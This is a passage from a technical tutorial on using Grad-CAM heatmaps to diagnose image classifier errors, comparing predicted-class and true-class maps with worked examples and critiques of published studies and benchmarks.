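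Changing the training data tests the suspected cause more directly than masking a few pictures, and here the result fits the hypothesis but isn't conclusive. The paper describes the test set for the retrained model as more balanced, so the two accuracies may not come from the same images. The new training pictures probably also differed in clothing, pose and setting, any of which could have raised accuracy. Comparing accuracy on female doctors and male nurses before and after retraining would be better evidence of whether the network had stopped relying on gender.

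A table of errors by gender would also have revealed the problem, but someone would have had to think of making it. The maps highlighted faces, which gave the researchers a reason to count the men and women in the training data.

### The same region: diseases that look alike

When the two maps highlight the same region, the network has usually located the right region but misclassified it. Such errors are likely with plant diseases. *A Compact and Efficient 1.251 Million Parameter Machine Learning CNN Model PD36-C* reports that its network confuses grey leaf spot and northern leaf blight in maize. Grey leaf spot has the lowest recall of the 38 classes, with the network missing 3.7% of its images. Early blight and target spot in tomatoes are another difficult pair.

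On some misclassified leaves, the study's heatmap concentrates on symptoms that resemble those of another disease. If a leaf has only one kind of lesion, the maps for both diseases will probably be bright there. Masking the whole lesion would then lower both logits and leave the gap between them about the same. A developer would learn more from masking only the lesion's edge or centre, or from the difference map described in the previous section.

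Neither map can show details that the network lost before the layer the maps are computed from. The network in *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* often mistakes CNV for drusen, small deposits in the retina. It reduces a scan of 224 by 224 pixels to 14 by 14 cells before classifying it. The researchers suspect that small structures may be lost in this reduction, which could explain the errors, but they note that they haven't tested this. One test would be to train the same network with a finer final grid.

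### A predicted-class map on the background or on a chance resemblance

Englebert and colleagues mention a model for detecting fractures in X-rays that seems to rely on the plaster cast instead of the break in the bone. A cast is an excellent sign of a fracture in a collection of hospital images, but it's useless for diagnosing a new injury. The model may classify most images with a cast correctly, so a developer who inspected only the errors could miss the problem.

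Masking works poorly here because the cast surrounds the bone, so a mask over one also covers the other. A better test would use X-rays of fresh fractures without a cast and of healed bones still in a cast. A model that relies on the cast should fail on both.

Englebert and colleagues also looked for errors where the predicted class was neither similar to the true one nor present elsewhere in the picture. They show two examples, in which VGG-16 classified one image as a strawberry and a picture of a compass as a chainsaw. The selection criteria rule out the first and third patterns in the table, so chance resemblance is the obvious explanation. The highlighted patch in the first image looks like a strawberry, and the one in the second has features typical of a chainsaw.

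They multiplied each image by its map to make the resemblance visible, leaving only the highlighted pixels. This shows that a person can see a strawberry in the patch. Running VGG-16 on the masked picture would show whether the patch is enough for the network too. They drew only the map for the predicted class, so it's also unclear whether the network registered much evidence for the compass. They excluded confusions between similar classes, such as two breeds of retriever, so the two cases don't indicate how often errors come from chance resemblances.

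### A weak or scattered true-class map

If the true-class map is faint everywhere, the network may have missed the object. Rescaling hides faintness, so a developer needs to compare the raw peak value with a reference, such as the typical peak on correctly classified images of the same class.

The height of a map's peak partly indicates whether the class is present. In one test, Selvaraju and colleagues drew a map for each of a network's five highest-scoring classes and rejected a class if its peak was below a threshold. A map counted as correct if the class was absent and they rejected it, or if the class was present and the map's brightest point lay on it. Grad-CAM was correct in 70.58% of cases, against 60.30% for an older method called c-MWP. Nearly three in ten Grad-CAM maps were wrong, so a low peak on a single image is only weak evidence that the class is absent.

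Grad-CAM can also miss an object because the map's cells are too large. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as a starting point for outlining objects, and in one failed example the maps didn't highlight the bicycles. They suspect a grid of 14 by 14 cells is too coarse for thin shapes. In another example the maps covered people's faces but not their clothes, perhaps because faces are the best evidence for "person". So a dark area over part of an object doesn't mean the network failed to recognise the whole object.

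Cropping the picture around the object and running the network again can help distinguish these causes. If the logit of T rises sharply, the object was probably too small in the original. If it barely changes, the training set may have too few pictures of that kind of object, or too few taken from that angle.

### What the "airliner" image shows about true-class maps

A clear true-class map can be just as hard to interpret. In an extreme case, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 classified it as "airliner". The maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the animals, although the probability of "boxer" had fallen from 0.40 to $1.1 \times 10^{-20}$ and that of "tiger cat" from 0.10 to $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$.

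This result shows the robustness that the researchers describe for locating the dog, but it also shows that a good true-class map does little to explain the classifier's error. In the mug example, suppose a fourth channel supports only a new class, "airliner", and raises its logit to 50. The bowl map is still (7, 4, 0, 3) and the bowl logit is still 3.5, but the probability of "bowl" falls from 37% to about $6 \times 10^{-21}$. The true-class map doesn't change because its formula includes nothing about the winning class.

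In the real photograph, the alteration also changed the scores of the animals. The ratio of two softmax probabilities depends only on the gap between the two logits, so the published probabilities are enough to calculate that gap:

$$\ln\frac{0.40}{0.10} \approx 1.4 \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{1.1\times10^{-20}}{6.5\times10^{-17}} \approx -8.7$$

The "boxer" logit was 1.4 above the "tiger cat" logit before the alteration and 8.7 below it afterwards. The gap changed by about 10, so at least one of the two logits must have moved by 5 or more. The finished heatmaps are robust in that they still highlight the right animals, but they don't show this large change in the scores they are supposed to explain.

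The figure leaves out the map for "airliner", which is the one that would show where the network found its evidence for an aircraft. A map for the probability of "boxer" would also have been more informative than the map for its logit. By Cai's formula from the previous section, with nearly all the probability on "airliner", it is approximately

$$E_{\text{boxer}}^{\text{prob}} \approx 1.1\times10^{-20}\,(E_{\text{boxer}} - E_{\text{airliner}})$$

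The tiny factor reflects the sharp drop in probability until the software rescales the map. The subtraction makes the map depend on the winning class too.

Maps for less extreme, ordinary errors have the same limitation. The volcano map would look much the same whether the model had scored "volcano" just below the predicted class or far below it. A true-class map should therefore always come with the probability and rank of its class.

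### Recent studies that map only the predicted class

Applied studies from 2025 and 2026 often illustrate errors with a few heatmaps for the predicted class. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* is the most careful of three examples. Its maps for four misclassified CNV scans have elongated or separate bright areas and look less focal than its maps for four correctly classified ones. Three of the misclassified scans were labelled "DME" (diabetic macular oedema, a build-up of fluid) by the model and one was labelled "drusen". The maps therefore suggest scattered support for those classes rather than for CNV.

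Eight images can be enough to suggest a difference. If the maps for errors and correct classifications were equally scattered, the four errors would have the four most scattered maps only 1 time in 70. But this calculation assumes that the images were chosen at random and that the rater didn't know which ones were errors. The scans are all CNV because they came from the first ten batches of a test set sorted by class, and neighbouring files may well come from the same patient. The study also didn't measure how scattered the maps were.

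The network was also more confident on the chosen correct scans (probabilities of 0.89 to 0.96) than on most of the chosen errors (0.54 to 0.94). Scattered maps might therefore go with low confidence, whether or not the answer is right. The four errors aren't typical either. The network called three of them "DME", but of its 268 errors on CNV scans, 176 were "drusen" and only 89 were "DME". The researchers say that the examples aren't enough to establish a general shift in the maps or to describe the other classes.

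Sagor, Ahad and colleagues (2025), in *A study on Deep Convolutional Neural Networks, transfer learning, and Mnet model*, are less cautious. Their network sorts cells from Pap smears, a screening test for cervical cancer, into five types. They write that errors occurred when the network focused on irrelevant areas, and give the example of a koilocytotic cell that it classified as superficial. But they also report that the network occasionally focused on irrelevant regions in images it classified correctly. Irrelevant focus can explain the errors only if it is more common in the misclassified images, and they don't compare the two rates. They also mark the irrelevant regions in the correct images as blue, which means little influence on their colour scale.

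Their confusion matrix shows only four errors in 38,416 predictions across all five rounds of cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves once as the test set. All four involve the dyskeratotic class, and none is the error in the example, so a reader can't tell how the illustrated mistakes relate to the reported accuracy of 99.99%.

The plant study, *A Compact and Efficient 1.251 Million Parameter Machine Learning CNN Model PD36-C*, doesn't name the target class of its maps for misclassified leaves. For four correctly classified leaves, it reports that the maps concentrate on visible lesions and says this confirms that the network bases its decisions on diseased tissue. Four leaves show that the network can do this but not that it usually does, and a highlighted lesion doesn't prove that the decision depends on it.

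A single well-chosen image can refute a general claim, such as "this network never uses the background". It can also suggest a hypothesis, as the highlighted faces did in the doctor and nurse example. A claim about how often something happens needs a random sample or all the errors, a measurement chosen in advance, and correctly classified images for comparison. This often takes little compute. The plant network's accuracy of 99.53% on 17,572 validation images leaves about 82 errors, so computing two maps for each would take only 164 backward passes.

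### When two classifiers disagree

Comparing two networks on the same image raises a similar problem, because most software draws each network's map for its own prediction by default. If the predictions differ, the maps can look different even if both networks use the same evidence.

Suppose a developer retrains the mug network, and the only effect is that the weight of the handle for "mug" drops from 2 to 1. The retrained network correctly classifies the photograph as a bowl.

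| Map before ReLU | a | b | c | d | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, mug | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Retrained network, mug | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Original network, bowl | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Retrained network, bowl | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Original network, mug minus bowl | −3 | 0 | 8 | −3 | 0.5 |
| Retrained network, mug minus bowl | −3 | 0 | 4 | −3 | −0.5 |

The two networks' maps for the bowl class are identical, so the original network already responded to the rim and base of the bowl as strongly as the retrained one does. When each map instead targets the network's own prediction, the brightest spot moves from c to a, which wrongly suggests that retraining taught the network to detect the rim and base.

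Using the same target for both networks removes this confusion, but one target may not be enough. The bowl maps alone would suggest that nothing had changed, while the mug maps show weaker evidence at c. A developer should therefore draw maps of both disputed classes for both networks, four in all. If the true label is a third class, the developer should also draw a map of it for each network.

The contrastive maps in the last two rows show most directly where the two networks disagree. The maps differ only at c, by 4, which accounts for all of the change in the lead from 0.5 to −0.5. Masking c confirms this, because "mug" then trails "bowl" by 1.5 in both networks and they no longer disagree.

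Contrastive maps also make it easier to compare networks with different designs. The raw values of single-class maps have no common scale, since adding the same channel weights to every class in one network changes its maps but not its predictions. The lead has the same meaning in every network because it equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities, and the contrastive map breaks it down by location, at least approximately. If the networks' grids differ in size, the developer can subtract the maps within each network and then enlarge both results to the size of the image.

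### Disagreements in practice

The doctor-and-nurse models are a real example of both kinds of comparison. Both models correctly predicted "nurse" for one photograph, so Selvaraju and colleagues drew both maps for that class. The original model's map highlighted the face, and the retrained model's map highlighted the short sleeves. Since the target was the same, the difference must come from the networks.

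In two photographs of doctors, the original model predicted "nurse" and the retrained one predicted "doctor". The first model's maps highlighted the face and hairstyle, and the second model's maps highlighted the white coat and stethoscope. Both the model and the target class changed between these maps. The original model's map for "doctor" would help to separate the two effects. If it also highlighted the coat and stethoscope, the original model was already responding to them, but the face influenced its prediction more. If it didn't, retraining probably taught the network to use them.

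The photograph that both models classified correctly is therefore the cleaner evidence of a change. It also shows that two networks can make the same prediction for different reasons. Checking only that a retrained or compressed network makes the same predictions as the original would not reveal such a difference.

Selvaraju and colleagues make a similar comparison with three versions of a system that answers questions about pictures. When asked whether a person was riding the waves, the versions built on AlexNet and VGG-16 answered "no", while the one built on VGG-19 correctly answered "yes". The maps for "no" centred on the person, and the map for "yes" covered the area around him. The researchers attribute the wrong answers to the focus on the person. But in all three versions, the evidence for "no" might lie in a different place from the evidence for "yes". Maps for "yes" from the two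 versions that answered "no" would have tested this.

Ensembles, which combine the outputs of several networks, need a common target too. If an ensemble averages logits, its map for a class is the average of the members' maps for that class, including the maps of members that predicted another class. Averaging each member's map for its own prediction would mix classes. If the ensemble averages probabilities, each member's map is multiplied by the factor $p_c(1-p_c)$ from the previous section. A member that is almost certain then contributes almost nothing to the map, even though it strongly influences the ensemble's prediction.

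### The AlexNet and VGG-16 trust study

A common target also let Selvaraju and colleagues test whether people can tell a better network from a worse one by its explanations. They compared VGG-16 with AlexNet on PASCAL VOC images, where VGG-16 had a mean average precision of 79.09 and AlexNet 69.20. This measure summarises how well a network ranks the images that contain each class, with 100 as the maximum. They kept only images that both networks classified correctly, so the predicted class and the true label were the same for both. People therefore could not identify the better network from a difference in class or a visible mistake.

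The researchers showed 54 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the name of the predicted object and one explanation each from AlexNet and VGG-16, varying which network came first. The workers rated which network seemed more reliable, from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) to +2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable). The average rating was 1.00 for Guided Backpropagation explanations and 1.27 for Guided Grad-CAM explanations.

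The workers preferred VGG-16, the more accurate network. Selvaraju and colleagues describe 1.27 as closer to "clearly more reliable", but on their scale it is closer to "slightly more reliable" (1). Most of the preference was there without Grad-CAM, since Guided Backpropagation alone scored 1.00. Its pictures barely depend on the target class and failed the tests by Adebayo and colleagues described earlier, so the workers may have partly responded to how the pictures looked, for example if those from VGG-16 were sharper.

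The study used only images that both networks classified correctly. This makes the comparison between networks fair, but it doesn't show whether people would choose the right network when the two disagree. A general preference for VGG-16 wouldn't help anyone recognise the images on which AlexNet is right and VGG-16 is wrong. The study also compared only one pair of networks, and it used Guided Grad-CAM pictures rather than plain heatmaps.

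## Cases without a single predicted class or a single true label

Comparing a predicted-class map with a true-class map assumes that the network picks one class from several and that the dataset records one correct class for each image. One of these assumptions often fails. A network may have a single output for a yes-or-no question, or a separate output for each of a dozen diseases. An image may carry the wrong label, or show several objects when the label names only one.

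### One output for two answers

Many yes-or-no classifiers produce a single logit $z$ for the positive class, and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-z)}$$

The prediction is usually "yes" if $p$ is above 0.5, which means that $z$ is above 0. There is no separate logit for "no", so Grad-CAM applied to $z$ always shows the evidence for "yes". If the prediction is "no", the heatmap shows evidence against it. Software that defaults to the highest-scoring class doesn't help, since there is only one output to choose.

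Reversing the sign of the gradients before ReLU makes Grad-CAM highlight the evidence for "no". This works because there are only two possible answers, so evidence against "yes" is always evidence for "no", which isn't the case with many classes.

Suppose a network has one output, "mug", and takes the bowl photograph from the earlier example as input. The network has the same three channels, no bias, and weights of 0.5 for the rim, 1 for the handle and −3 for the base.

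| Map | a | b | c | d | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ReLU | −4 | 2 | 4 | −6 | −1 |
| Default heatmap | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Heatmap with the sign reversed | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2.5 |

The logit is −1 and the probability of a mug is 27%, so the network correctly predicts "no mug". The default heatmap peaks at c, on the fold in the tablecloth that looks like a handle. A reader who took this heatmap as an explanation of the prediction would wrongly conclude that the fold counted against a mug. The reversed heatmap highlights the base at a and d, which did count against a mug.

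Zhang, Bieri and Günther (2024), in *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes*, automate the choice by differentiating $|z|$ instead of $z$, which reverses the sign whenever the answer is "no". Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, do the same in a study of bias in face classifiers. They write that standard Grad-CAM can only create maps for positive predictions in such networks. It does create a map for a negative prediction, but the map answers the wrong question. Zhang and colleagues compared the two versions on faces for which a network had answered "no" to one of four attributes. The default maps highlighted various unexpected regions, and only the reversed ones concentrated on the relevant part of the face. (They judged relevance by where a person would expect the evidence to be, so this tests localisation more than faithfulness.)

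The map for $|z|$ is already contrastive, like the maps for a two-class softmax probability. So when the network is wrong, a single picture with a different colour for each sign shows both the predicted-class map and the true-class map.

### When the answer comes from the bias

Sometimes the reversed map is almost empty. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, many of them rare (only 2.3% of the training faces are bald). They marked the part of the image where each attribute should be visible and measured the share of the map that fell inside it. For "bald", the share was 0.744 when the network predicted "yes" and 0.001 when it predicted "no". For a second network, trained with extra weight on the rarer label, the shares were 0.687 and 0.431.

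They conclude that the first network's common answers depend almost entirely on the bias or on the corners of the image, which contain nothing useful. Their measure can't distinguish these explanations because it counts a blank map as zero. But in a network that ends with global average pooling and one linear layer, a completely blank reversed map proves that the bias determined the answer. The map before reversal and ReLU then has no negative values, so its average can't be negative, and only a negative bias can have made $z$ negative.

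In the mug example, suppose the base channel is zero everywhere and the bias is −3. The map before ReLU becomes (2, 2, 4, 0), which averages 2, so the logit is again −1 and the probability is still 27%. But now no part of the photograph lowers the mug logit. The network predicts "no mug" by default, unless the evidence for a mug outweighs the bias.

Other negative answers do have visible evidence in the image. *Automated artifact detection in abbreviated dynamic contrast-enhanced (DCE) MRI-derived maximum intensity projections* describes a classifier that checks breast scans for image artifacts, with maps that always explain the predicted class. A radiologist found that the maps seemed to follow sharply outlined blood vessels on scans correctly classified as artifact-free. On false alarms, some maps highlighted regions that looked blurred. Sharp edges are plausible evidence for a clean scan,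 but it is harder to say what in a picture would be evidence for "not bald".

### Several findings on one X-ray

A multi-label classifier makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each label. A network for chest X-rays might have one output for fluid around the lungs and another for an enlarged heart, each with its own threshold. It may predict several findings or none, so there is no single predicted class. Grad-CAM software that defaults to the highest-scoring output will draw one map even if four findings exceeded their thresholds, or if none did.

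The findings also aren't mutually exclusive, unlike classes under softmax. A patient can have both fluid and an enlarged heart, so the alternative to "fluid" is "no fluid" rather than "enlarged heart". Each finding therefore needs its own pair of maps, one for "present" and one, with the sign reversed, for "absent". The same X-ray can be a true positive for one finding and a false negative for another.

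| Case | Map for "present" | Map for "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | Evidence for the correct answer | Evidence against it, which was too weak |
| False positive | What the network took for the finding (predicted class) | Evidence for the true label, which was too weak |
| False negative | Evidence for the true label, which was too weak | What counted against the finding (predicted class) |

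For true positives and false positives, the natural map to draw is the one for "present". For false negatives, a developer needs the maps for both "present" and "absent" to see whether the network responded to the disease at all.

MathWorks' official MATLAB example *Investigate ECG Signal Classifications Using Grad-CAM* misdescribes the errors it explains. Its network looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in recordings of the heart. The text describes recordings wrongly classified as atrial fibrillation, but the code selects recordings of atrial fibrillation that the network missed, then draws each map for the predicted label. A reader who trusts the text will take the highlighted heartbeats for false signs of the disease, when they are evidence for another label. The example also says that such maps can reveal whether the model is missing key features, but a map for "atrial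 fibrillation" would be better suited to that.

The same ambiguity affects written descriptions of errors. *Leveraging Multi-Annotator Label Uncertainties as Privileged Information for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* uses Score-CAM on a network that detects the syndrome. It reports that in wrong predictions the model either concentrates on the right region or doesn't highlight it. In a missed case, a bright patch on the diseased lung means that the network found some evidence of disease there if the target class was "present", but that it treated the diseased tissue as healthy if the target was "absent".

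### A map for a finding that the network judged absent

When the network gives a negative answer, the map for "present" can still be bright for several reasons. The disease may be there, with evidence just short of the threshold. The network may have responded to a different disease that looks similar. Or the evidence may be negligible, and the map is bright only because it was rescaled. The logit, the threshold and the map's peak value before rescaling help distinguish these cases.

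The threshold matters for the sign as well. A screening programme that wants to miss few patients might count any probability above 10% as positive, which corresponds to a logit threshold $t$ of

$$t = \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx -2.2$$

If the decision threshold $t$ for the logit $z$ is below −1, a finding with a logit of −1 counts as present. Differentiating $|z|$ would still reverse the gradient's sign, so the map would show evidence for absence. The target should be $|z-t|$, whose gradient with respect to $z$ changes sign at the threshold.

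*Enhancing Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification Using an Improved Ranking Loss* shows an X-ray labeled "No Finding" and reports that the model focuses on parts of the lung that appear healthy. If a network has a separate output for "No Finding", the map is an ordinary Grad-CAM map for that output. If "No Finding" only means that every disease scored below its threshold, there is no single score to explain, and a map for any one disease leaves out the others.

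### How well the maps locate findings in CheXlocalize

The CheXlocalize benchmark measures how well heatmaps locate findings on chest X-rays. Its developers trained ensembles of 30 networks and drew a separate map for each of ten findings. They turned each map into an outline by keeping only its brighter part. Two radiologists drew the correct outlines, and three others drew a second set to show how well people do. The two measures are the overlap between outlines and the hit rate, which is the share of cases in which the map's brightest point lies inside the correct outline.

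Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 was the best combination. Averaged over the ten findings, its overlap was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' (95% confidence interval 18.1% to 35.0%), and its hit rate was 29.4% lower (15.0% to 43.2%). The results varied greatly between findings, with overlap 76.2% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56.1% higher for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung. The maps were worse for findings that were small or had complex shapes. Good classification did not guarantee a good map. For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the network had an AUROC of 0.969, but the map's brightest point hit the device in only 35.7% of cases.

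These main results cover only true positives, because the developers didn't want to penalise the maps for the network's classification errors. That is reasonable for comparing explanation methods. But the predicted class and the true label are the same on a true positive, so the results don't show how well a map for either one works when the network makes an error.

They do help with reading a map of a missed finding. The benchmark also found that maps located findings better when the network was more confident, and in a miss the network wasn't confident enough to predict the finding. The map for "present" is therefore probably less accurate on misses than on true positives. If the map highlights an area beside the lesion, the network may have relied on the wrong area, or the map may be imprecise.

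### When the label is wrong or incomplete

When a model's prediction appears wrong, the error may also be in the dataset's label. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a team of seven trained annotators. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, which includes the 3.8% of images that contain no object from any ImageNet class. Of all the images, 33.3% had more than one valid label.

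Other counts differ, mostly because their methods differ. Volkov and colleagues list four earlier estimates of the share of images with several labels, ranging from 11.0% to 21.6%. They say their own figure is higher because they first tried to label every visible object. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) finds about 16% for the same images and about 48% for ImageNetV2, a newer test set, but its labels for the two sets come from different relabelling projects. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites an older estimate that 5.83% of labels are wrong. The older study could easily have missed some wrong labels, because its crowd workers reviewed only images that an algorithm had flagged.

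Many of these faults come from how ImageNet was made. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators saw one proposed label at a time and decided whether it fitted the image, ignoring any other objects, so a label could pass without naming the most prominent object.

Wrong labels are much more common among a network's errors than in the dataset as a whole. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used the new annotations to check the images that 103 public classifiers got wrong. The label was wrong for 11.1% of all images, 28% of those that one ResNet-50 misclassified, and 61% of those that all 66 classifiers in the main group misclassified. A developer who collects errors to draw heatmaps will therefore also collect many wrongly labeled images, especially if they choose images that several networks get wrong.

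When the label is wrong, the prediction can be wrong too. Volkov and colleagues tested ten models on the 4,150 images whose original label was wrong but which contained an object from another ImageNet class. The predictions matched the new labels in only 29% to 46% of cases, depending on the model and on whether the image had one valid label or several.

### Using the two maps to find images to relabel

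The two maps can suggest that a label needs checking. If both are strong and cover different objects, as with the volcano and the sandbar, the label may be correct but incomplete. If the predicted-class map covers a clear object and the network found hardly any evidence for the true label, the label may be wrong. Volkov and colleagues show an image labelled "pier" that contains a suspension bridge and a cliff but no pier. A good network might well produce the second kind of pair for this image.

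The same pair of maps can also occur when the label is correct but the network failed to detect the object. If both maps cover one object, they can't show which class is right. In another relabelled image, the label was "Saharan horned viper" but the snake was a sidewinder. To a non-expert, the two species look almost identical, and both maps would presumably cover the snake. The annotators confirmed the correction with a reverse image search, which led them to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Some classes, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer", can't be separated at all. Volkov and colleagues treat these two as equivalent, so neither map is needed to explain an "error" between them.

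Scores alone are enough to find many wrong labels. Guo ranked images by the average probability that the 66 classifiers gave to the label, and 58% of the lowest 3.8% had a wrong label. It makes sense to select images this way and then use the maps to show a reviewer where to look. The reviewer should name the objects before seeing the maps, since Volkov and colleagues warn that even optional, anonymised model predictions may nudge annotators towards certain labels.

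Careful reviewers still disagree about whether an image's original label is right. Guo found that two large human relabellings of ImageNet's validation images agree on this for only 86% of images. If several labels are valid or in dispute, there is no single true-class map, and the developer should draw a map for each label that has support. A prediction that matches any valid label isn't an error, even if the dataset records it as one.

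### Near ties between the top two classes

The predicted class can also be uncertain. In the original mug example, "mug" and "bowl" tie when the handle activation at c is 3. Just above and just below that value, the results are:

| Handle activation at c | Probability of mug | Probability of bowl | Mug map | Bowl map | Map drawn by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.01 | 49.2% | 48.9% | (4, 4, 6.02, 0) | (7, 4, 0, 3) | Mug |
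| 2.99 | 48.9% | 49.2% | (4, 4, 5.98, 0) | (7, 4, 0, 3) | Bowl |

No value in either map changes by more than 0.04, but the brightest spot in the default heatmap moves from c to a. Someone comparing the two heatmaps would think the network had switched to different evidence. If the true label is "bowl", the first case also counts as an error and the second as a success, although the network processes them almost identically.

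With a single output, every bright cell in the predicted class's map goes dark when $z$ crosses zero, because the sign of the gradient reverses. Serianni and colleagues average maps for $|z|$ over many faces, so two nearly identical faces with logits of 0.1 and −0.1 contribute maps with no bright cell in common.

Near a tie, it is better to show both maps on the same scale, with their scores. The difference map also helps because it hardly changes at the tie. In the example, it goes from (−3, 0, 6.02, −3) to (−3, 0, 5.98, −3).

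Near ties have no standard cut-off, but a developer can check for one by shifting or cropping the image slightly a few times and seeing whether the predicted class changes. Larger changes to the crop often change it. Guo took the correctly labelled images that ResNet-50 misclassified in the standard central crop and tried 324 other crops at different positions and zoom levels. For 90% of the images, at least one crop produced the correct label. Most of these images probably weren't near ties, since zooming can change a picture a great deal, but the result shows how much the predicted class can depend on how the image is prepared.

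### Regression

A regression network predicts a number instead of a class, but Grad-CAM still works if the user supplies a single value to differentiate. MathWorks gives the example of a network that estimates how far a handwritten digit has been rotated. The network predicts 26.6 degrees for a digit rotated by 29 degrees. The example differentiates this output directly, so the map shows what pushed the estimate up. Seeing what pushed the estimate down is more useful when it is too low, as it is here, but requires reversing the sign of the gradient.

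The true value has no map of its own, because the network has no output for "29 degrees". A user could try to bring it in by differentiating the negative squared error, $-(y-29)^2$, where $y$ is the prediction. The gradient is

$$2\,(29-y)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

With $y$ at 26.6, the factor in front is about 4.9, and rescaling removes it, so the heatmap is the same as before. If the network had predicted 31 degrees, the factor would be negative and the map would show what pushed the estimate down instead of what pushed it up. The true value only determines which of these the map shows.

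## Which label to use when testing explanation methods

Researchers test methods such as Grad-CAM in two main ways. A localisation test compares a map with an object's annotation, usually a hand-drawn box or outline. A perturbation test hides or keeps the pixels ranked highest in the map and records how the network's output changes. For every image, both tests need a target class for the map and a class for the scoring. The scoring class determines which box to compare in a localisation test and which class's score to track in a perturbation test. If the two classes differ, a good map can score poorly.

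### How accuracy gets into a localisation score

The ImageNet localisation challenge asks for a class and a box together. Selvaraju and colleagues drew the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class, kept the pixels above 15% of its maximum, and put a box around the largest connected region. An answer is right only if the class is right and the box matches an annotated one, meaning that the two boxes share at least half of the area they cover together. If $a$ is the share of images with the right class and $q$ is the share of those that also have a good box, then

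$$\text{top-1 localisation accuracy} = a \times q$$

Only $q$ depends on the map. The published errors are enough to calculate it:

| | Grad-CAM on VGG-16 | CAM on VGG-16-GAP |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation error | 56.51% | 57.20% |
| Classification error | 30.38% | 33.40% |
| Right class and right box | 43.49% | 42.80% |
| Right class | 69.62% | 66.60% |
| Wrong box among images with the right class | 37.5% | 35.7% |

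In the results published by Selvaraju and colleagues, Grad-CAM has a lower top-1 localisation error than CAM because VGG-16, the network used with Grad-CAM, is the better classifier. When the network gets the class right, CAM's box is wrong less often than Grad-CAM's.

The reversal doesn't prove that CAM draws better maps, because VGG-16-GAP, the retrained version that CAM needs, correctly classifies a different set of images. Suppose VGG-16 gets right everything that VGG-16-GAP does, plus another 3.02% of the images. Grad-CAM would then still be ahead of CAM on the shared images if its box were wrong on more than 77% of the extra ones. That is possible, since the extra images are probably harder, but 77% is about twice Grad-CAM's overall rate of wrong boxes.

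When all the methods explain the same network, $a$ is the same for each, so accuracy can't change their ranking. Among images that VGG-16 classified correctly, the box was wrong for 37.5% with Grad-CAM, 44.2% with an older gradient method and 58.2% with c-MWP. The published errors rank the methods in the same order.

### Supplying the true class

Researchers who locate objects using only image-level labels often also report GT-known localisation ("GT" stands for ground truth). They draw the map for the true label, whatever the network predicted, and check only whether the box is correct, so a wrong class prediction no longer counts automatically as a failure.

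Selvaraju and colleagues don't report this measure, but their top-5 results give part of it. In the top-5 version of the challenge, the network makes five guesses, each with its own box, and an image passes if one guess has both the right class and the right box. The box that decides whether an image passes therefore comes from the true-class map, even if the network ranked the true label fifth.

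Moving from top-1 to top-5 adds the images whose true label ranked second to fifth, which are 19.49% of the total. Localisation accuracy rises by 10.10 percentage points, from 43.49% to 53.59%, so the true-class map gave a good box on about 52% of these misclassified images, compared with 62% of the correctly classified ones. This is rare numerical evidence of how true-class maps perform on misclassified images. The rate may be lower partly because these photographs are harder, for example with a small or partly hidden object.

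The true label was outside the top five for the remaining 10.89% of images, and the results don't show how good the boxes were for those images. Grad-CAM's GT-known accuracy is therefore between 53.6% and 64.5%. The same calculation for CAM gives 54.9% to 67.1%, so the published figures can't show which method is better by this measure.

GT-known localisation reduces the effect of classifier accuracy but doesn't remove it. Suppose a method gives a good box on 62% of correctly classified images and 52% of misclassified ones. If the network's accuracy rises from 70% to 85% and both rates stay the same, top-1 localisation accuracy rises from about 43% to 53%, while GT-known accuracy rises only from 59% to 60.5%.

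### The pointing game

The pointing game also uses the true label as the target class, but it doesn't need a box around the map. It counts a hit if the map's brightest point lies inside any annotated object of that class. The score is the number of hits divided by the total number of hits and misses.

Because the class is always present, this test can't show whether a method produces convincing maps for absent classes. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore used the variant described earlier, which lets a method reject any of the network's five highest-scoring classes. In that variant, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%.

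These percentages need a baseline. If a photograph contains two of the classes, at least three of the network's top five predictions are wrong, so a method that rejected every map would score at least 60% on it. The variant also makes the test depend on the network's predictions again, because an object whose class is missing from the top five never gets a map and so can't lower a method's score.

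*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) still uses the ordinary pointing game to test ten kinds of map on everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012 and on brain scans with tumours. For the photographs, it compares each map with the boxes of the predicted class instead of the true label. It discards images with no box for the predicted class, which reduces the set from 1,500 to 1,401.

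This test of predicted-class maps covers only correct predictions, because it leaves out images without a box for the predicted class, which are the ones the network got wrong. It also covers only one class per photograph. If the network's top class is "person" and the picture also shows a bicycle, the test doesn't check the bicycle map.

Grad-CAM hit the object in 89.01% of the photographs but only 19.91% of the brain scans. Much of this gap comes from size, since the objects fill 44.4% of a photograph on average and the tumours about 3.3% of a scan. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore also report lift, which is the share of the map's total brightness that falls inside the annotation divided by the share of the image the annotation covers. A uniform map has a lift of 1. Grad-CAM's median lift was 1.53 on the photographs and 1.65 on the scans, so by this measure it did slightly better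 on the tumours.

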